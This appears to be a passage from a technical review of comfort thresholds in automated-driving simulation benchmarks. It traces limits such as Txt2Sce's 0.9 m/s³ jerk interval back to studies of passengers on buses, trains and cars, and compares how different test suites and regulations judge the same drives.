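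The actual motion can also be much smoother than the plan. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined driving models on NAVSIM, where each model produces a single four-second plan and a separate controller steers the simulated car along it. For one model, Qwen-Drive, peak acceleration averaged 1.65 m/s² and peak deceleration 1.88 m/s² in the plans, but only 0.28 and 0.53 m/s² in the simulated motion. Because each test uses only one plan, switching between inconsistent plans can't add roughness, and the controller smooths out much of the roughness within the plan. When Zhu and colleagues removed over 70% of the heading jitter from another model's plans, its average NAVSIM score changed by less than 0.01.

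Txt2Sce records speed and braking while the simulation runs, so its jerk values describe how the car actually moved. This is the right choice for judging what a passenger would feel, but it makes the cause of a rough ride harder to find. Autoware's jerk limits apply to planned speed, and the car can exceed them even if every plan stays within them. A developer who also logs the plans can narrow down the cause. If the plans are smooth but the drive is rough, the fault probably lies in inconsistency between successive plans or in the controller. If the plans are rough, the planner is the first place to look.

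## Which passengers do the comfort limits come from?

Ji and colleagues cite two studies of public transport for their smoothness intervals. Going by the order of the citations, Martin and Litwhiler's *An Investigation of Acceleration and Jerk Profiles of Public Transportation Vehicles* (2008) is cited for the jerk interval, and *Insight into the lateral ride discomfort thresholds of young-adult bus passengers* (2019), by Nguyen, NguyenDinh and colleagues, for the yaw-rate interval. Both studies concern vehicles in which many passengers stand, whereas Txt2Sce applies the intervals to a car. The yaw-rate limit of 10 °/s doesn't appear in the 2019 study. That study does include 0.9 m/s³, but for sideways jerk.

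### The search for 0.9 m/s³

Delton Martin and Dale Litwhiler of Pennsylvania State University measured how city buses and subway trains speed up and brake. They chose these vehicles because passengers often have to stand in them. A standing person has a higher centre of mass and a smaller base than a seated one, and must push or pull with the limbs to stay upright whenever the acceleration changes. Martin and Litwhiler were most interested in the jolt at the end of a stop.

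Martin and Litwhiler used no human subjects, so any comfort limit in their paper can't come from their own tests on passengers. Their abstract and introduction give no jerk limit. Measurements of buses and trains show how these vehicles move, but not how much movement people tolerate.

A later paper, *Toward a Comfortable Driving Experience for a Self-Driving Shuttle Bus* (Bae, Moon and Seo, 2019), cites the project and uses similar numbers with different units. It limits acceleration to 0.9 m/s² and jerk to 0.6 m/s³, both forwards and sideways. Bae, Moon and Seo set these limits in a program that plans the shuttle's speed and evaluate it in software simulations, so the limits are not findings about passengers.

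Hoberock's *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles* (1976) reviews eleven studies with human subjects. Most of them found steady accelerations of 0.11 to 0.15 g (1.1 to 1.5 m/s²) acceptable. Hoberock thought passengers were unlikely to accept a jerk above 0.30 g per second (2.9 m/s³), which is more than three times Txt2Sce's limit. Hoberock declined to recommend any particular combination of acceleration and jerk because the studies' methods differed too much.

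The survey contains one recommendation close to 0.9 m/s³. To design fast pedestrian conveyors, the British researcher A. C. Browning filmed people standing on a moving trolley. A panel judged that fit adults moved only slightly when the trolley's acceleration reached 0.09 g within one second, a jerk of 0.88 m/s³. For the general public, the corresponding jerk was 0.54 m/s³. Nothing links these figures to Txt2Sce's limit.

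A Japanese National Railways study in the same survey gives a better idea of how passengers judge a jerk of 0.9 m/s³. About 50 college students and some railway employees rode a train as it braked from roughly 70 km/h and rated the jerk as the braking ended. The shares below are interpolated from the percentages that Hoberock reprints.

| Position on the train | Share who felt a jerk of 0.9 m/s³ strongly |
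|---|---|
| Sitting sideways, crowded | 9% |
| Sitting sideways, uncrowded | 21% |
| Standing, facing forward | 43% |
| Standing, facing backward | 48% |

So the number is a plausible limit for a train on which nearly half the standing passengers would feel the jolt strongly, and a cautious one for seated passengers. People can also feel a jolt strongly without discomfort, and Hoberock notes that passengers who felt a deceleration strongly didn't always find it unacceptable.

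Matsui's study, also from Japan, shows how much a jerk limit depends on whom it protects. About 40 male students gave 7,000 ratings in 169 braking tests, and Matsui took the rating "remarkable" as the limit for normal braking. For forward-facing seated passengers, the average rating reached that level at a jerk of 1.2 g per second (12 m/s³). To account for more sensitive passengers, Matsui also calculated where the average plus one standard deviation reached "remarkable", which was at 0.3 g per second (2.9 m/s³). For sideways-facing passengers, seated or standing, the limit by this stricter criterion was 0.12 g per second (1.2 m/s³). All these values are above 0.9 m/s³, and those for forward-facing seated passengers, as in a car, are the furthest above it.

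### Bus passengers in Singapore

Nguyen and colleagues tested 26 young adults on a shuttle bus in Singapore during a 45-minute round trip with small roundabouts, tight bends and junctions. Eleven sat, eight leaned against a surface and seven stood, and each kept the same position throughout. Whenever they felt uncomfortable, they pressed a button in a phone app to rate the discomfort from 1 ("not uncomfortable") to 5 ("extremely uncomfortable"). Three phones delivered no data. An accelerometer on one of the seats recorded the motion, and the researchers reduced its signal to one reading per second before comparing it with the ratings in 48 turns. Another 11 people then rode a different route.

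The two trips produced 258 ratings of level 3 or higher. The motion values in this table are medians.

| Rating | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Lateral jerk (m/s³) | Length of turn (s) | Sitting | Leaning | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortable | 1.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 79 | 31 | 37 |
| Very uncomfortable | 1.75 | 0.75 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 63 |
| Extremely uncomfortable | 2.0 | 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 22 |

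The last three columns count the ratings from each group. Half of the 34 people whose ratings arrived were sitting, but they gave only three of the 111 ratings above "uncomfortable". The upper two levels therefore describe almost entirely people who were leaning or standing.

Nguyen and colleagues propose the three lateral accelerations as comfort thresholds. Each is the median for the turns that passengers gave a particular rating, so about half of the "uncomfortable" ratings came from turns below 1.5 m/s². The medians also don't show how many passengers went through an equally sharp turn without complaint. The ratings overlap heavily, since the lateral accelerations within each rating level have a standard deviation of 0.4 or 0.5 m/s², about twice the gap between adjacent thresholds.

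The median lateral jerk in the turns rated extremely uncomfortable was 0.9 m/s³, which is also the top of the range that American highway design guidance recommends for comfort where a straight road leads gradually into a curve (0.3 to 0.9 m/s³). Neither figure applies to speeding up or braking, which Txt2Sce uses its jerk interval to assess.

Jerk was also a poor guide to the ratings. When Nguyen and colleagues combined several measures of motion in one statistical model, lateral acceleration had the strongest effect and the length of the turn had a smaller one. Lateral jerk had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.84). The model explained a little over half of the variation between turns, and they attribute much of the rest to human factors such as tiredness and inconsistent button presses. One man pressed "uncomfortable" 59 times, then rated the whole trip as not uncomfortable and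 called it his best bus ride in six years.

### From lateral acceleration to yaw rate

Yaw rate is not among the quantities that Nguyen and colleagues report. Converting their thresholds gives a different yaw-rate limit at every speed.

| Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Speed at which it equals 10 °/s | Yaw rate at 5 m/s (°/s) | Yaw rate at 20 m/s (°/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.6 m/s (31 km/h) | 17 | 4.3 |
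| 1.75 | 10.0 m/s (36 km/h) | 20 | 5.0 |
| 2.0 | 11.5 m/s (41 km/h) | 23 | 5.7 |

A limit of 10 °/s therefore roughly matches the level that passengers called "uncomfortable" only near 31 km/h. At 5 m/s, a car can turn 70% faster than Txt2Sce allows before reaching the level that the bus passengers called uncomfortable. At 20 m/s, a car can stay within the limit while making turns far sharper than those that standing passengers found extremely uncomfortable.

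The study itself contains a method that avoids this problem. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an automated bus work out its speed for each bend from the radius R and the chosen lateral acceleration:

$$v=\sqrt{a_{\text{lat}}\,R}$$

They would limit lateral acceleration to 1.5 m/s² when many passengers are standing and 1.75 m/s² when all are seated. On a bend with a 10 m radius, the stricter limit allows a speed of up to 3.9 m/s (14 km/h), which gives a yaw rate of 22 °/s. Txt2Sce's oracle would report a smoothness issue for a bus taking the bend at that speed.

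### Experiments in cars

The most detailed data on jolts in a car come from *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023), which tested 23 university staff and students with an average age of 29. They sat with their eyes closed in the front half of a Toyota Yaris, mounted on a platform that pushed them forwards, backwards or to one side. Each motion was a single pulse of acceleration that rose to a peak, reversed to an equal peak in the opposite direction and returned to zero. The 136 pulses had peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks of 1 to 15 m/s³.

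After each pulse, participants gave a number for their discomfort relative to a reference pulse worth 100, so a motion twice as uncomfortable scored 200. At the end, they said which numbers corresponded to seven verbal ratings, from "excellent" to "terrible". This let de Winkel and colleagues put everyone on a common scale and estimate the highest peak acceleration for each rating:

| Rating | Forwards (m/s²) | Backwards (m/s²) | Sideways (m/s²) |
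|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

These values apply to smooth, wave-shaped pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³. Pulses with straight-sided peaks were slightly more comfortable, and their limits are 0.26 m/s² higher. Some of the figures for "very bad" are extrapolations, because they exceed 2 m/s², the strongest pulse in the experiment. De Winkel and colleagues suggest the upper end of "so-so" as a limit for acceptable acceleration.

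Higher jerk slightly reduced discomfort overall, which was unexpected. In the model for all participants, an extra 1 m/s² of peak acceleration raised discomfort by about 2.3 points on the seven-point scale, while raising peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³ lowered it by about 0.7 points. This is probably because a pulse with the same peak acceleration and higher jerk ends sooner. Some participants said that the briefest pulses were too short to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. Higher jerk increased discomfort for 6 of the 23 participants and reduced it for 12. The experiment didn't include an abrupt step in acceleration, like the end of a hard stop, so it can't rule out that very high jerk is unpleasant.

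Peak jerk exceeded 0.9 m/s³ in every pulse, so an oracle that applied this limit to it would flag all 136, including the gentlest forward ones, whose peak acceleration of 0.4 m/s² falls in the "very good" range. Txt2Sce averages jerk over one second, which gives a more sensible result. If a car is moving steadily and then receives a pulse lasting less than a second, the largest change in acceleration over one second is the pulse's peak acceleration. For such pulses, a limit of 0.9 m/s³ therefore works as an acceleration limit of 0.9 m/s², which is almost exactly where "good" ends for forward motion. Although this agreement appears to be a coincidence, it makes the averaged limit strict but not unreasonable for brief jolts.

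The experiment leaves the same question open for ordinary braking, in which deceleration builds up over a second or more and then persists. The platform could move only about half a metre from its centre, so it couldn't reproduce strong acceleration with low jerk, as a real car can. Guo, Kedia and colleagues describe repeatable braking tests in *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle*, a technical report from the US standards institute NIST. The tests use different speeds and stopping distances and record acceleration, jerk and braking time.

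An early experiment in Hoberock's survey suggests that people accept firm braking in cars. At General Motors' proving ground, raters judged a stop from 70 mph (113 km/h) at an average of 0.27 g (2.6 m/s²) comfortable, and one at 0.34 g undesirable but not alarming. But the raters were eight of the company's department heads or their assistants. A later study of automated transit vehicles compared 12 transport specialists with 94 research laboratory staff. The male specialists gave milder ratings than the male staff in all but one comparison.

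A larger and more recent experiment used a real car with a human driver. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* (2025) describes rides by 60 people aged 21 to 28 on a test track in Xi'an, China. Half of them were prone to motion sickness. Each person went through 54 manoeuvres in about 30 minutes: ordinary acceleration to 60 km/h, ordinary braking to a stop, sudden slowing followed by acceleration, lane changes, and turns at 20 to 40 km/h. After each manoeuvre, the passenger pressed a button for "discomfort" or "no discomfort". A phone on the passenger's upper back recorded how the body moved.

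Passengers often disagreed about the same motion. The researchers compared pairs of passengers of the same sex and with similar susceptibility to motion sickness, and found that the uncomfortable passenger's body had swayed faster. They consider changes in the body's angular velocity the main cause of discomfort. They mean the passenger pitching forward or rolling sideways, not the car's yaw rate, so the finding doesn't support a yaw-rate limit of 10 °/s. Two people can sway differently in the same car, so a log of the car's motion can't fully explain their discomfort.

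Standard vibration measures don't solve the problem either. ISO 2631, a standard for human exposure to vibration, weights each frequency by its effect on the body. By that measure, the turns in Singapore ranged from "not uncomfortable" to "a little uncomfortable", which didn't match the ratings. In the Yaris simulator, the standard's vibration model predicted that discomfort would rise with frequency, but discomfort fell. For a typical participant, the standard's model accounted for 24% of the variation in ratings, compared with 75% for a simple model based mainly on peak acceleration, direction and pulse shape. The standard is designed for continuous shaking, whereas a turn or a stop is a single event.

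### Posture and expectation

Standing passengers can lose their balance, which seated car passengers can't. In the 1930s, an American engineer named Hirshfeld stood 110 people aged 11 to 78 in a small car on a track and accelerated it until they grabbed a rail or moved a foot. According to Hoberock, these were the average accelerations they reached:

| Position | Acceleration at loss of balance (m/s²) |
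|---|---|
| Facing backward, no support | 1.3 |
| Facing forward, no support | 1.6 |
| Facing sideways, no support | 1.9 |
| Facing forward, holding an overhead strap | 2.3 |
| Facing forward, holding a vertical pole | 2.7 |

Holding a pole raised the limit by about two thirds. Hirshfeld also found that a somewhat higher jerk could help people stay upright. At an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², riders kept their balance in 42% of tests at the lowest of three jerk levels and in 70% at the highest, about 2 m/s³. Hirshfeld explained that people notice a firm start at once and brace themselves, but react too late to a gentle one. With a jerk of 3 m/s³ or more, however, nobody stayed upright at an acceleration of 1.1 m/s². A jerk limit of 0.9 m/s³ would have excluded the starts that these standing passengers handled best.

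Expectation matters for seated passengers too. Gebhard (1970) argued in *Acceleration and Comfort in Public Ground Transportation* that how much acceleration people accept depends crucially on whether they are prepared when the motion begins. Seated airline passengers expecting take-off don't mind acceleration that would make it hard to get out of the seat. De Winkel and colleagues' participants, who had their eyes closed, said not knowing what was coming was itself uncomfortable. A view of the road might therefore raise the limits in their table, at least when passengers can see a reason to brake. Someone reading in an automated car may be closer to the eyes-closed condition.

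Seat direction matters because a seat supports the body unevenly. When a car speeds up, the backrest pushes a forward-facing passenger along, but in a turn much less holds the body in place. De Winkel and colleagues found sideways motion the least comfortable. Someone facing sideways in a shuttle feels braking as a sideways push. Many of the old railway experiments used sideways seats, so their limits for "longitudinal" motion are partly lateral limits.

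### Duration and motion sickness

A tolerable motion can become unpleasant when it goes on for long. None of the studies in Hoberock's survey tested how the length of a test affected its results or how people respond to repeated starts and stops, and almost all of them measured one start or stop at a time. In Singapore, passengers reported more discomfort in longer turns, even after allowing for lateral acceleration. One woman who stood for the whole 45-minute trip rated it uncomfortable because she was tired, although during the trip she had mostly pressed the buttons for mild discomfort or none.

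Motion sickness depends on slow motion that continues for a long time. Nguyen and colleagues associate it with swaying at about 0.1 to 0.5 Hz, or one cycle every two to ten seconds. Txt2Sce's jerk limit is least sensitive at the slow end of that range. In bad stop-and-go driving, for example, a car's acceleration might swing smoothly between +1.4 and −1.4 m/s² every ten seconds, with its speed rising and falling by 16 km/h each time. Its jerk never exceeds 0.88 m/s³, so it passes a limit of 0.9 m/s³ under any version of the rule that ignores the jerk's sign, however long the drive lasts, even though a single brisk start would fail.

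### What carries over from a bus to a car

Limits on forward acceleration seem to carry over reasonably well from public transport to cars. Hoberock's range for public transport, 1.1 to 1.5 m/s², includes the 1.23 m/s² that people in the Yaris simulator found just acceptable, although the passengers, vehicles and rating scales differed. Such a limit may still be strict for a real car, because Gebhard found that the values for public transport were about 0.10 g (1 m/s²) below what car users accept.

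Lateral acceleration limits also transfer from one group of seated passengers to another if a tester treats the limit as a range. Seated bus passengers began to feel uncomfortable at about 1.55 m/s², which is within the simulator's "bad" range for sideways motion, 0.98 to 1.64 m/s². The two upper thresholds from Singapore are less useful for a car because they come almost entirely from people who were leaning or standing.

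Jerk limits transfer poorly, partly because researchers filter the signal in different ways. De Winkel and colleagues describe a study of Swedish trains in which 20% of passengers reported discomfort at a lateral acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and a lateral jerk of 0.42 m/s³. With a different filter, the figures were 0.52 m/s² and 1.18 m/s³. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* gives 0.84 and 0.42 as the point at which discomfort begins in automated vehicles, without mentioning trains or filters. A tester who applied 0.42 m/s³ to an unfiltered log from a simulated car would be using a limit that came from train passengers and a filtered signal.

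For a car with seated passengers, a tester could replace the yaw-rate interval with a lateral-acceleration limit between about 1 and 1.5 m/s², and judge forward motion mainly by acceleration. For an automated shuttle with standing passengers, a stricter jerk limit is justified, and the test should specify whether they have something to hold.

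## How much does the verdict depend on the limits chosen?

Txt2Sce's jerk limit is strict compared with those of other test suites. NAVSIM's comfort check allows more than four times as much forward jerk and more than five times the yaw rate, so the same drive can count as rough in one suite and comfortable in another. Much of the difference arises because some limits are based on what passengers like, some on how people drive, and some on the rules a vehicle must meet to be approved for sale.

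### Limits from human drivers

NAVSIM took its comfort limits from nuPlan, an earlier benchmark built by the self-driving company Motional. The nuPlan documentation (2023) lists seven limits, covering acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration, yaw rate, yaw acceleration, forward jerk and total jerk. A drive fails the comfort check if it exceeds any of them, even for a moment.

The developers determined these limits "empirically from examination of a dataset of expert trajectories", meaning recorded human driving. The description of the check gives no percentile or other rule for deriving the limits from the recordings, so a reader can't tell what share of the human drives exceeded them.

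Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) report in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that human drivers passed the comfort check in 99.9% of scenes. This only weakly supports the limits, because NAVSIM's scenes come from nuPlan's recordings, and drivers will naturally pass a test based on driving like theirs.

A simple program that keeps the car going straight at constant speed scored even higher, at 100%. In the harder scenes that Dauner and colleagues selected for training, the program left the drivable area about 41% of the time and still had a perfect comfort score. The easiest way to pass a comfort check is to keep speed and direction constant, even when that is unsafe, so the check can't replace safety checks.

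nuPlan avoids one of Txt2Sce's problems by limiting both yaw rate (0.95 radians per second, or 54 °/s) and lateral acceleration (4.89 m/s²). The yaw-rate limit is stricter up to 5.1 m/s, or about 19 km/h. Above that speed the lateral-acceleration limit is stricter, so the permitted yaw rate falls as the car goes faster. At 30 m/s it is 9.3 °/s, slightly less than Txt2Sce allows.

The limits have barely changed since. The Autoware Foundation's adaptation of NAVSIM's newer score keeps all seven limits but applies them differently. It joins each four-second plan to the car's previous 1.5 seconds of motion, so a jolt at the start of a plan now counts. It also compares each plan with the one before and fails the pair if their accelerations typically differ by more than 0.7 m/s² or their jerks by more than 0.5 m/s³. If the human driver in the recording also broke the limits, the tool ignores the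 failure, except in the comparison between plans.

Exceeding a comfort limit also has little effect on the score. In NAVSIM's original score, comfort has a weight of 2 out of 12, so failing it removes at most a sixth of the maximum score. In the newer version, the two comfort checks together have a weight of 4 out of 16.

### Limits from developers

*SCENORITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that searches for scenarios in which Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, drives badly. It flags a drive when acceleration or braking exceeds 4 m/s², the thresholds Apollo's own developers had set for grading their software. The tool also checks for collisions, speeding by more than 8 km/h, and lane changes that keep the car on the line between two lanes for more than five seconds.

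Developers can't easily dismiss a failure to meet their own limits, but using those limits doesn't show that they suit passengers. Almanee and colleagues describe hard acceleration and braking as inducing motion sickness, yet one brief peak above 4 m/s² is weak evidence of motion sickness, which builds up through slow, repeated swaying. They also tested Apollo without simulating its control software, so the car followed the planned motion exactly. The limits were therefore applied to Apollo's plans rather than to how a real car would have carried them out.

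DriveFuzz's cut-off for hard acceleration and braking, 0.6 g or 5.9 m/s², is looser still. For hard turns, Kim and colleagues divide the car's sideways speed by the steering-wheel angle and count a frame if the result is at least 0.18 and the angle at least 20. They set both numbers by trial. Hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turns and skids all enter a driving-quality score:

$$\text{score} = -\left(n_{\text{acc}} + n_{\text{brake}} + n_{\text{turn}} + n_{\text{over}} + n_{\text{under}} + \frac{c}{d_{\min}}\right)$$

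Each n is a number of frames, and "over" and "under" mean oversteer and understeer (the car turning more or less than the driver steers). The distance d is the closest the car came to any other road user, and c is an adjustable weight. DriveFuzz further alters low-scoring scenarios to try to cause a crash or a traffic violation.

Another team at Motional, the company behind nuPlan, used much tighter limits for a different purpose. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz et al., 2024) describes a program that turns the rough output of an experimental planner into a path that a real car can follow. The paper counts braking as a violation when it exceeds 2.5 m/s² at speeds below 10 m/s or 1.5 m/s² above 20 m/s, and the limit falls linearly in between. The limit for speeding up falls from 2.0 to 1.0 m/s² between 10 and 15 m/s. Above 20 m/s, nuPlan therefore permits braking 2.7 times as hard as *Lab2Car*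 does.

These tight limits produced useful warnings. In one set-up on a private track, a learned planner called Urban Driver violated them 45 times in 1.8 km, or about 25 times per kilometre. Heim and colleagues kept it off public roads because its ride was uncomfortable and it tended to get stuck after stopping. A different planner later drove in Las Vegas, with about nine violations per kilometre.

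### Limits in regulations and standards

Under UN Regulation No 79, which covers steering equipment, a passenger car's lane-keeping system may not produce lateral acceleration above 3 m/s² or lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, above 5 m/s³. ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, limits both braking and the jerk as braking builds up. Above 20 m/s, the limits are 3.5 m/s² averaged over two seconds for braking and 2.5 m/s³ averaged over one second for jerk. Below 5 m/s, they are 5 m/s² and 5 m/s³.

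Both documents specify an averaging period for their jerk limits, which makes the limits much easier to apply consistently. ISO 15622 uses the same one-second period as Txt2Sce, but its strictest jerk limit is nearly three times as high. These rules apply to systems that assist a human driver, so a fully automated car that exceeds their limits is not necessarily breaking any law.

| Test suite or rule | Speeding up (m/s²) | Braking (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) | Turning | Origin |
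|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Txt2Sce | – | – | 0.9, one-second average | 10 °/s, one-second average | Attributed to studies of public transport |
| nuPlan and NAVSIM | 2.40 | 4.05 | 4.13 forward, 8.37 total | 4.89 m/s², 54 °/s and 111 °/s² | Recorded human driving |
| scenoRITA | 4 | 4 | – | – | Apollo's developers |
| DriveFuzz | 5.9 | 5.9 | – | Sideways speed divided by steering angle | US road safety agency, and trial |
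| Lab2Car | 2.0 to 1.0 | 2.5 to 1.5 | – | – | Developers at Motional |
| UN Regulation No 79 | – | – | 5 sideways, half-second average | 3 m/s² | Vehicle approval |
| ISO 15622 | 4 to 2 | 5 to 3.5 | 5 to 2.5 in braking, one-second average | – | Industry standard |

(Where a cell gives a range, the limit tightens as speed rises.)

### Four drives under every set of limits

Four short, invented drives show how far these limits disagree:

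- **Junction turn:** The car turns at 5 m/s on a radius of 10 m, and takes one second to reach its full yaw rate of 29 °/s. Its lateral acceleration is 2.5 m/s².
- **Fast bend:** The car takes a bend at 30 m/s (108 km/h), building up over two seconds to a yaw rate of 9 °/s. Its lateral acceleration is 4.7 m/s².
- **Firm braking:** At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car builds up a deceleration of 3 m/s² over one second, holds it, and releases the brake just as gradually.
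- **Emergency stop:** The car stops from 40 km/h like the reference driver that Tran and colleagues use, reaching 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds.

| Limits | Junction turn | Fast bend | Firm braking | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Txt2Sce | flagged | passes | flagged | flagged |
| nuPlan and NAVSIM | passes | passes | passes | flagged |
| scenoRITA | no limit | no limit | passes | flagged |
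| DriveFuzz | depends on steering | depends on steering | passes | flagged |
| Lab2Car | no limit | no limit | flagged | flagged |
| UN Regulation No 79 | passes | flagged | no limit | no limit |
| ISO 15622 | no limit | no limit | flagged | flagged |

("Flagged" means that the drive exceeds a limit, whatever the suite does about it. The rules for driver assistance appear only for comparison, since a lane-keeping system doesn't turn at junctions and cruise control leaves emergency stops to other systems.)

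The junction turn, an everyday manoeuvre, fails only Txt2Sce's limits. The fast bend passes the limits in both Txt2Sce and nuPlan, even though its lateral acceleration is more than twice the level at which standing bus passengers in Singapore felt extremely uncomfortable. Two other suites have no limit that applies to it, and only the UN regulation would rule it out.

The suites judge the firm braking differently because their limits serve different purposes. Human drivers regularly brake this hard, so limits drawn from their driving allow it. A passenger may still dislike it, and Lab2Car's limits are close to what people in de Winkel's car simulator found acceptable. NAVSIM's "comfort" limits are set at the extremes of what human drivers did, so passing shows only that a car drove no more roughly than people sometimes do.

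The emergency stop violates every set of limits that covers braking, even though the situation may have required it. When Guo and colleagues compared replayed traffic with full CARLA drives, versions of their model with better comfort scores, like those with better collision scores, tended to drive worse. They think this is because many of the CARLA scenarios contain a hazard that calls for abrupt braking. Heim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in simulation. When they made Urban Driver yield to other road users instead of ignoring them, collisions fell from 0.057 to 0.010 per scenario, while acceleration violations rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

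One remedy is to let the limit depend on the scene. For part of their training in CARLA, Guo and colleagues mark a plan as uncomfortable only if it accelerates or turns harder than an expert driving program did in the same situation. Under this rule, a junction turn at 29 °/s is acceptable if the expert also turned that fast. The Autoware Foundation's tool similarly ignores failures that also occurred when the human drove. Both methods need a reference drive for every scenario, and newly generated scenarios don't have one. Both also accept rough driving when the reference drive was equally rough.

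### The same limits with different results

The verdict depends on more than the limits chosen. Guo and colleagues list comfort scores for ten driving models on NAVSIM. Eight scored 100, and the other two scored 99.8 and 99.9. They left comfort out of their results for variants of their own model because every variant scored 100. On Bench2Drive, which took its comfort limits from the same source as NAVSIM, scores ranged from 16 to 52. Their own model scored 100 on NAVSIM and 28 on Bench2Drive.

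The comparison isn't controlled, because NAVSIM evaluates a four-second plan after a controller has smoothed it, whereas Bench2Drive evaluates whole drives of about 150 m, each with a dangerous situation. Bench2Drive's program also contained the errors in sampling rate and units that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found. But the comparison does show that a limit copied from one suite to another doesn't stay equally strict. A check that nearly every model passes can't be used to rank them, and one that most models fail most of the time may be measuring something other than comfort.

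A limit can also mislead when it is compared with a statistic it wasn't set for. nuPlan's limit of 4.13 m/s³ applies to the highest jerk in a drive, but Ceresini and colleagues cite nuPlan when they call an average executed jerk under 2.5 m/s³ "below commonly accepted thresholds for ride comfort". A car with no jerk for four fifths of a drive and 6.6 m/s³ for the rest averages 1.32 m/s³ but fails nuPlan's check.

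### Recounting the failures

Ji and colleagues give results for only one pair of smoothness intervals. With those intervals, the oracle flagged at least 85% of the 1,832 runs. If the intervals were so wide that no run exceeded them, the other checks would still flag 645 runs, or 35%. The choice of smoothness limits can therefore change the overall failure rate by at least 50 percentage points, even if Autoware drives the same way.

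A tester can measure this sensitivity without running any more simulations, by saving the highest value from each drive instead of only the verdict. If $m_i$ is the highest value in drive i, the share of n drives that fail at a limit L is

$$F(L) = \frac{\text{number of drives with } m_i > L}{n}$$

Suppose ten drives have peak jerks of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.2, 2.9, 3.4 and 6.0 m/s³, all calculated with the same one-second average. Seven fail at a limit of 0.9, three at 2.5 and one at 4.13. Raising the limit from 3.5 to 5.9 changes no verdicts, because no drive has a peak in that range, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.7 lets three more drives pass. A verdict that holds over a wide range of limits is better evidence about the car than one that changes with a small adjustment.

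Recounting violations at a different limit is easy for drives that a tester chose in advance, but less so for drives found by a search. Almanee and colleagues guide their search by the highest acceleration and hardest braking in each drive, not by the thresholds, and they let each simulation continue after a violation. The saved drives would therefore be the same at another limit, and only the later step that removes duplicate violations would need repeating.

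DriveFuzz is different because its cut-offs influence which scenario it tries next. At 20 frames per second, a two-second stop at 0.5 g adds 40 frames to the count if the cut-off is 0.5 g, but none if it is 0.6 g. Changing the cut-off would therefore make the search favour other scenarios, and it might find other bugs. DriveFuzz also ends a drive at the first collision or traffic violation, so the log doesn't show what would have happened next.

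The frame rate has a similar effect. One second of hard braking counts 20 times at 20 frames per second and 100 times at 100. If c is 1, passing half a metre from a pedestrian lowers the score by 2 at either rate. At the higher frame rate, the search therefore gives far more weight to rough driving than to near misses. Counting seconds instead of frames would prevent this.

### Why the same test can pass and then fail

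A drive close to a limit may pass on one run and fail on the next, even with the same scenario and software. Testers call such a test flaky. This can happen when the simulator runs slower than real time, because an ADS that follows the computer's clock may then receive its sensor data late and brake at a different moment. Kim and colleagues prevent this by making the ADS use the simulator's clock. Limits on computing time can also affect the verdict. In a 2023 nuPlan competition, each planner had one second of computing time per simulation step before the simulation timed out, so a planner close to that limit could fail on a slower computer without driving any worse.

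Another cause is randomness inside the driving software. Ceresini and colleagues built a planner from a family of models that usually start from random noise and refine it into a plan, so the same view of the road can lead to different plans. They start their planner from zero every time instead, so identical images produce identical commands. They also fix the starting conditions of every test scenario.

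Even with these precautions, separate programs may exchange messages in a slightly different order from one run to the next, and the resulting differences can grow through the simulation loop. Jerk is especially sensitive to these differences. With a time step of 50 milliseconds and no smoothing, a difference of 1 cm/s in a single logged speed can push jerk past nuPlan's limit for forward jerk.

A simple model shows how often the verdict would change. Suppose the highest value in a drive varies between repeats around a typical value μ, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that one run exceeds the limit L is

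$$p = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the given value.

| Typical value | One run fails | Two runs disagree | At least one of five fails | Most of five fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ below the limit | 2% | 4% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 1σ below the limit | 16% | 27% | 58% | 3% |
| At the limit | 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
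| 1σ above the limit | 84% | 27% | over 99.9% | 97% |

The model is too simple for some scenarios. At a junction, for example, a car may go first on some runs and wait on others, so the results form two separate groups and their average represents neither group. A tester should look at the individual values before relying on σ.

### Margins and repeated runs

The best way to combine repeated runs depends on what the limit is for. If a car hits a pedestrian in one run out of five, the fault is real and one failure should be enough. For comfort, the same rule would flag more than half of the drives whose peak values are typically one standard deviation below the limit. A majority vote would flag 3% of them, and comparing the average of the five peak values with the limit would flag about 1%. Averaging flags fewer because it uses how far each run was from the limit, not only which side it was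 on.

Most drives don't need to be repeated. A tester can run a few scenarios ten times each to estimate σ, then accept any drive more than 2σ below the limit, reject any drive more than 2σ above it, and repeat only those in between. If a tenth of Txt2Sce's 1,832 scenarios fell in that band, running each of those four more times would take about 730 simulations, compared with more than 7,300 if every scenario were repeated.

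The margin accounts for variation between runs but does not correct a badly chosen limit. For example, if the junction turn were repeated a hundred times, every run would fall outside Txt2Sce's yaw-rate interval and fail.

Rerunning scenarios matters more when a search selects them than when they come from a fixed test set. DriveFuzz picks the scenario with the worst score from each group. That score can be partly due to chance, so it will tend to be milder on a second run. Repeating the whole search doesn't solve this. Almanee and colleagues ran each of their three search methods five times on each of three maps, which shows how much search results vary but not whether a particular drive would get the same verdict twice.

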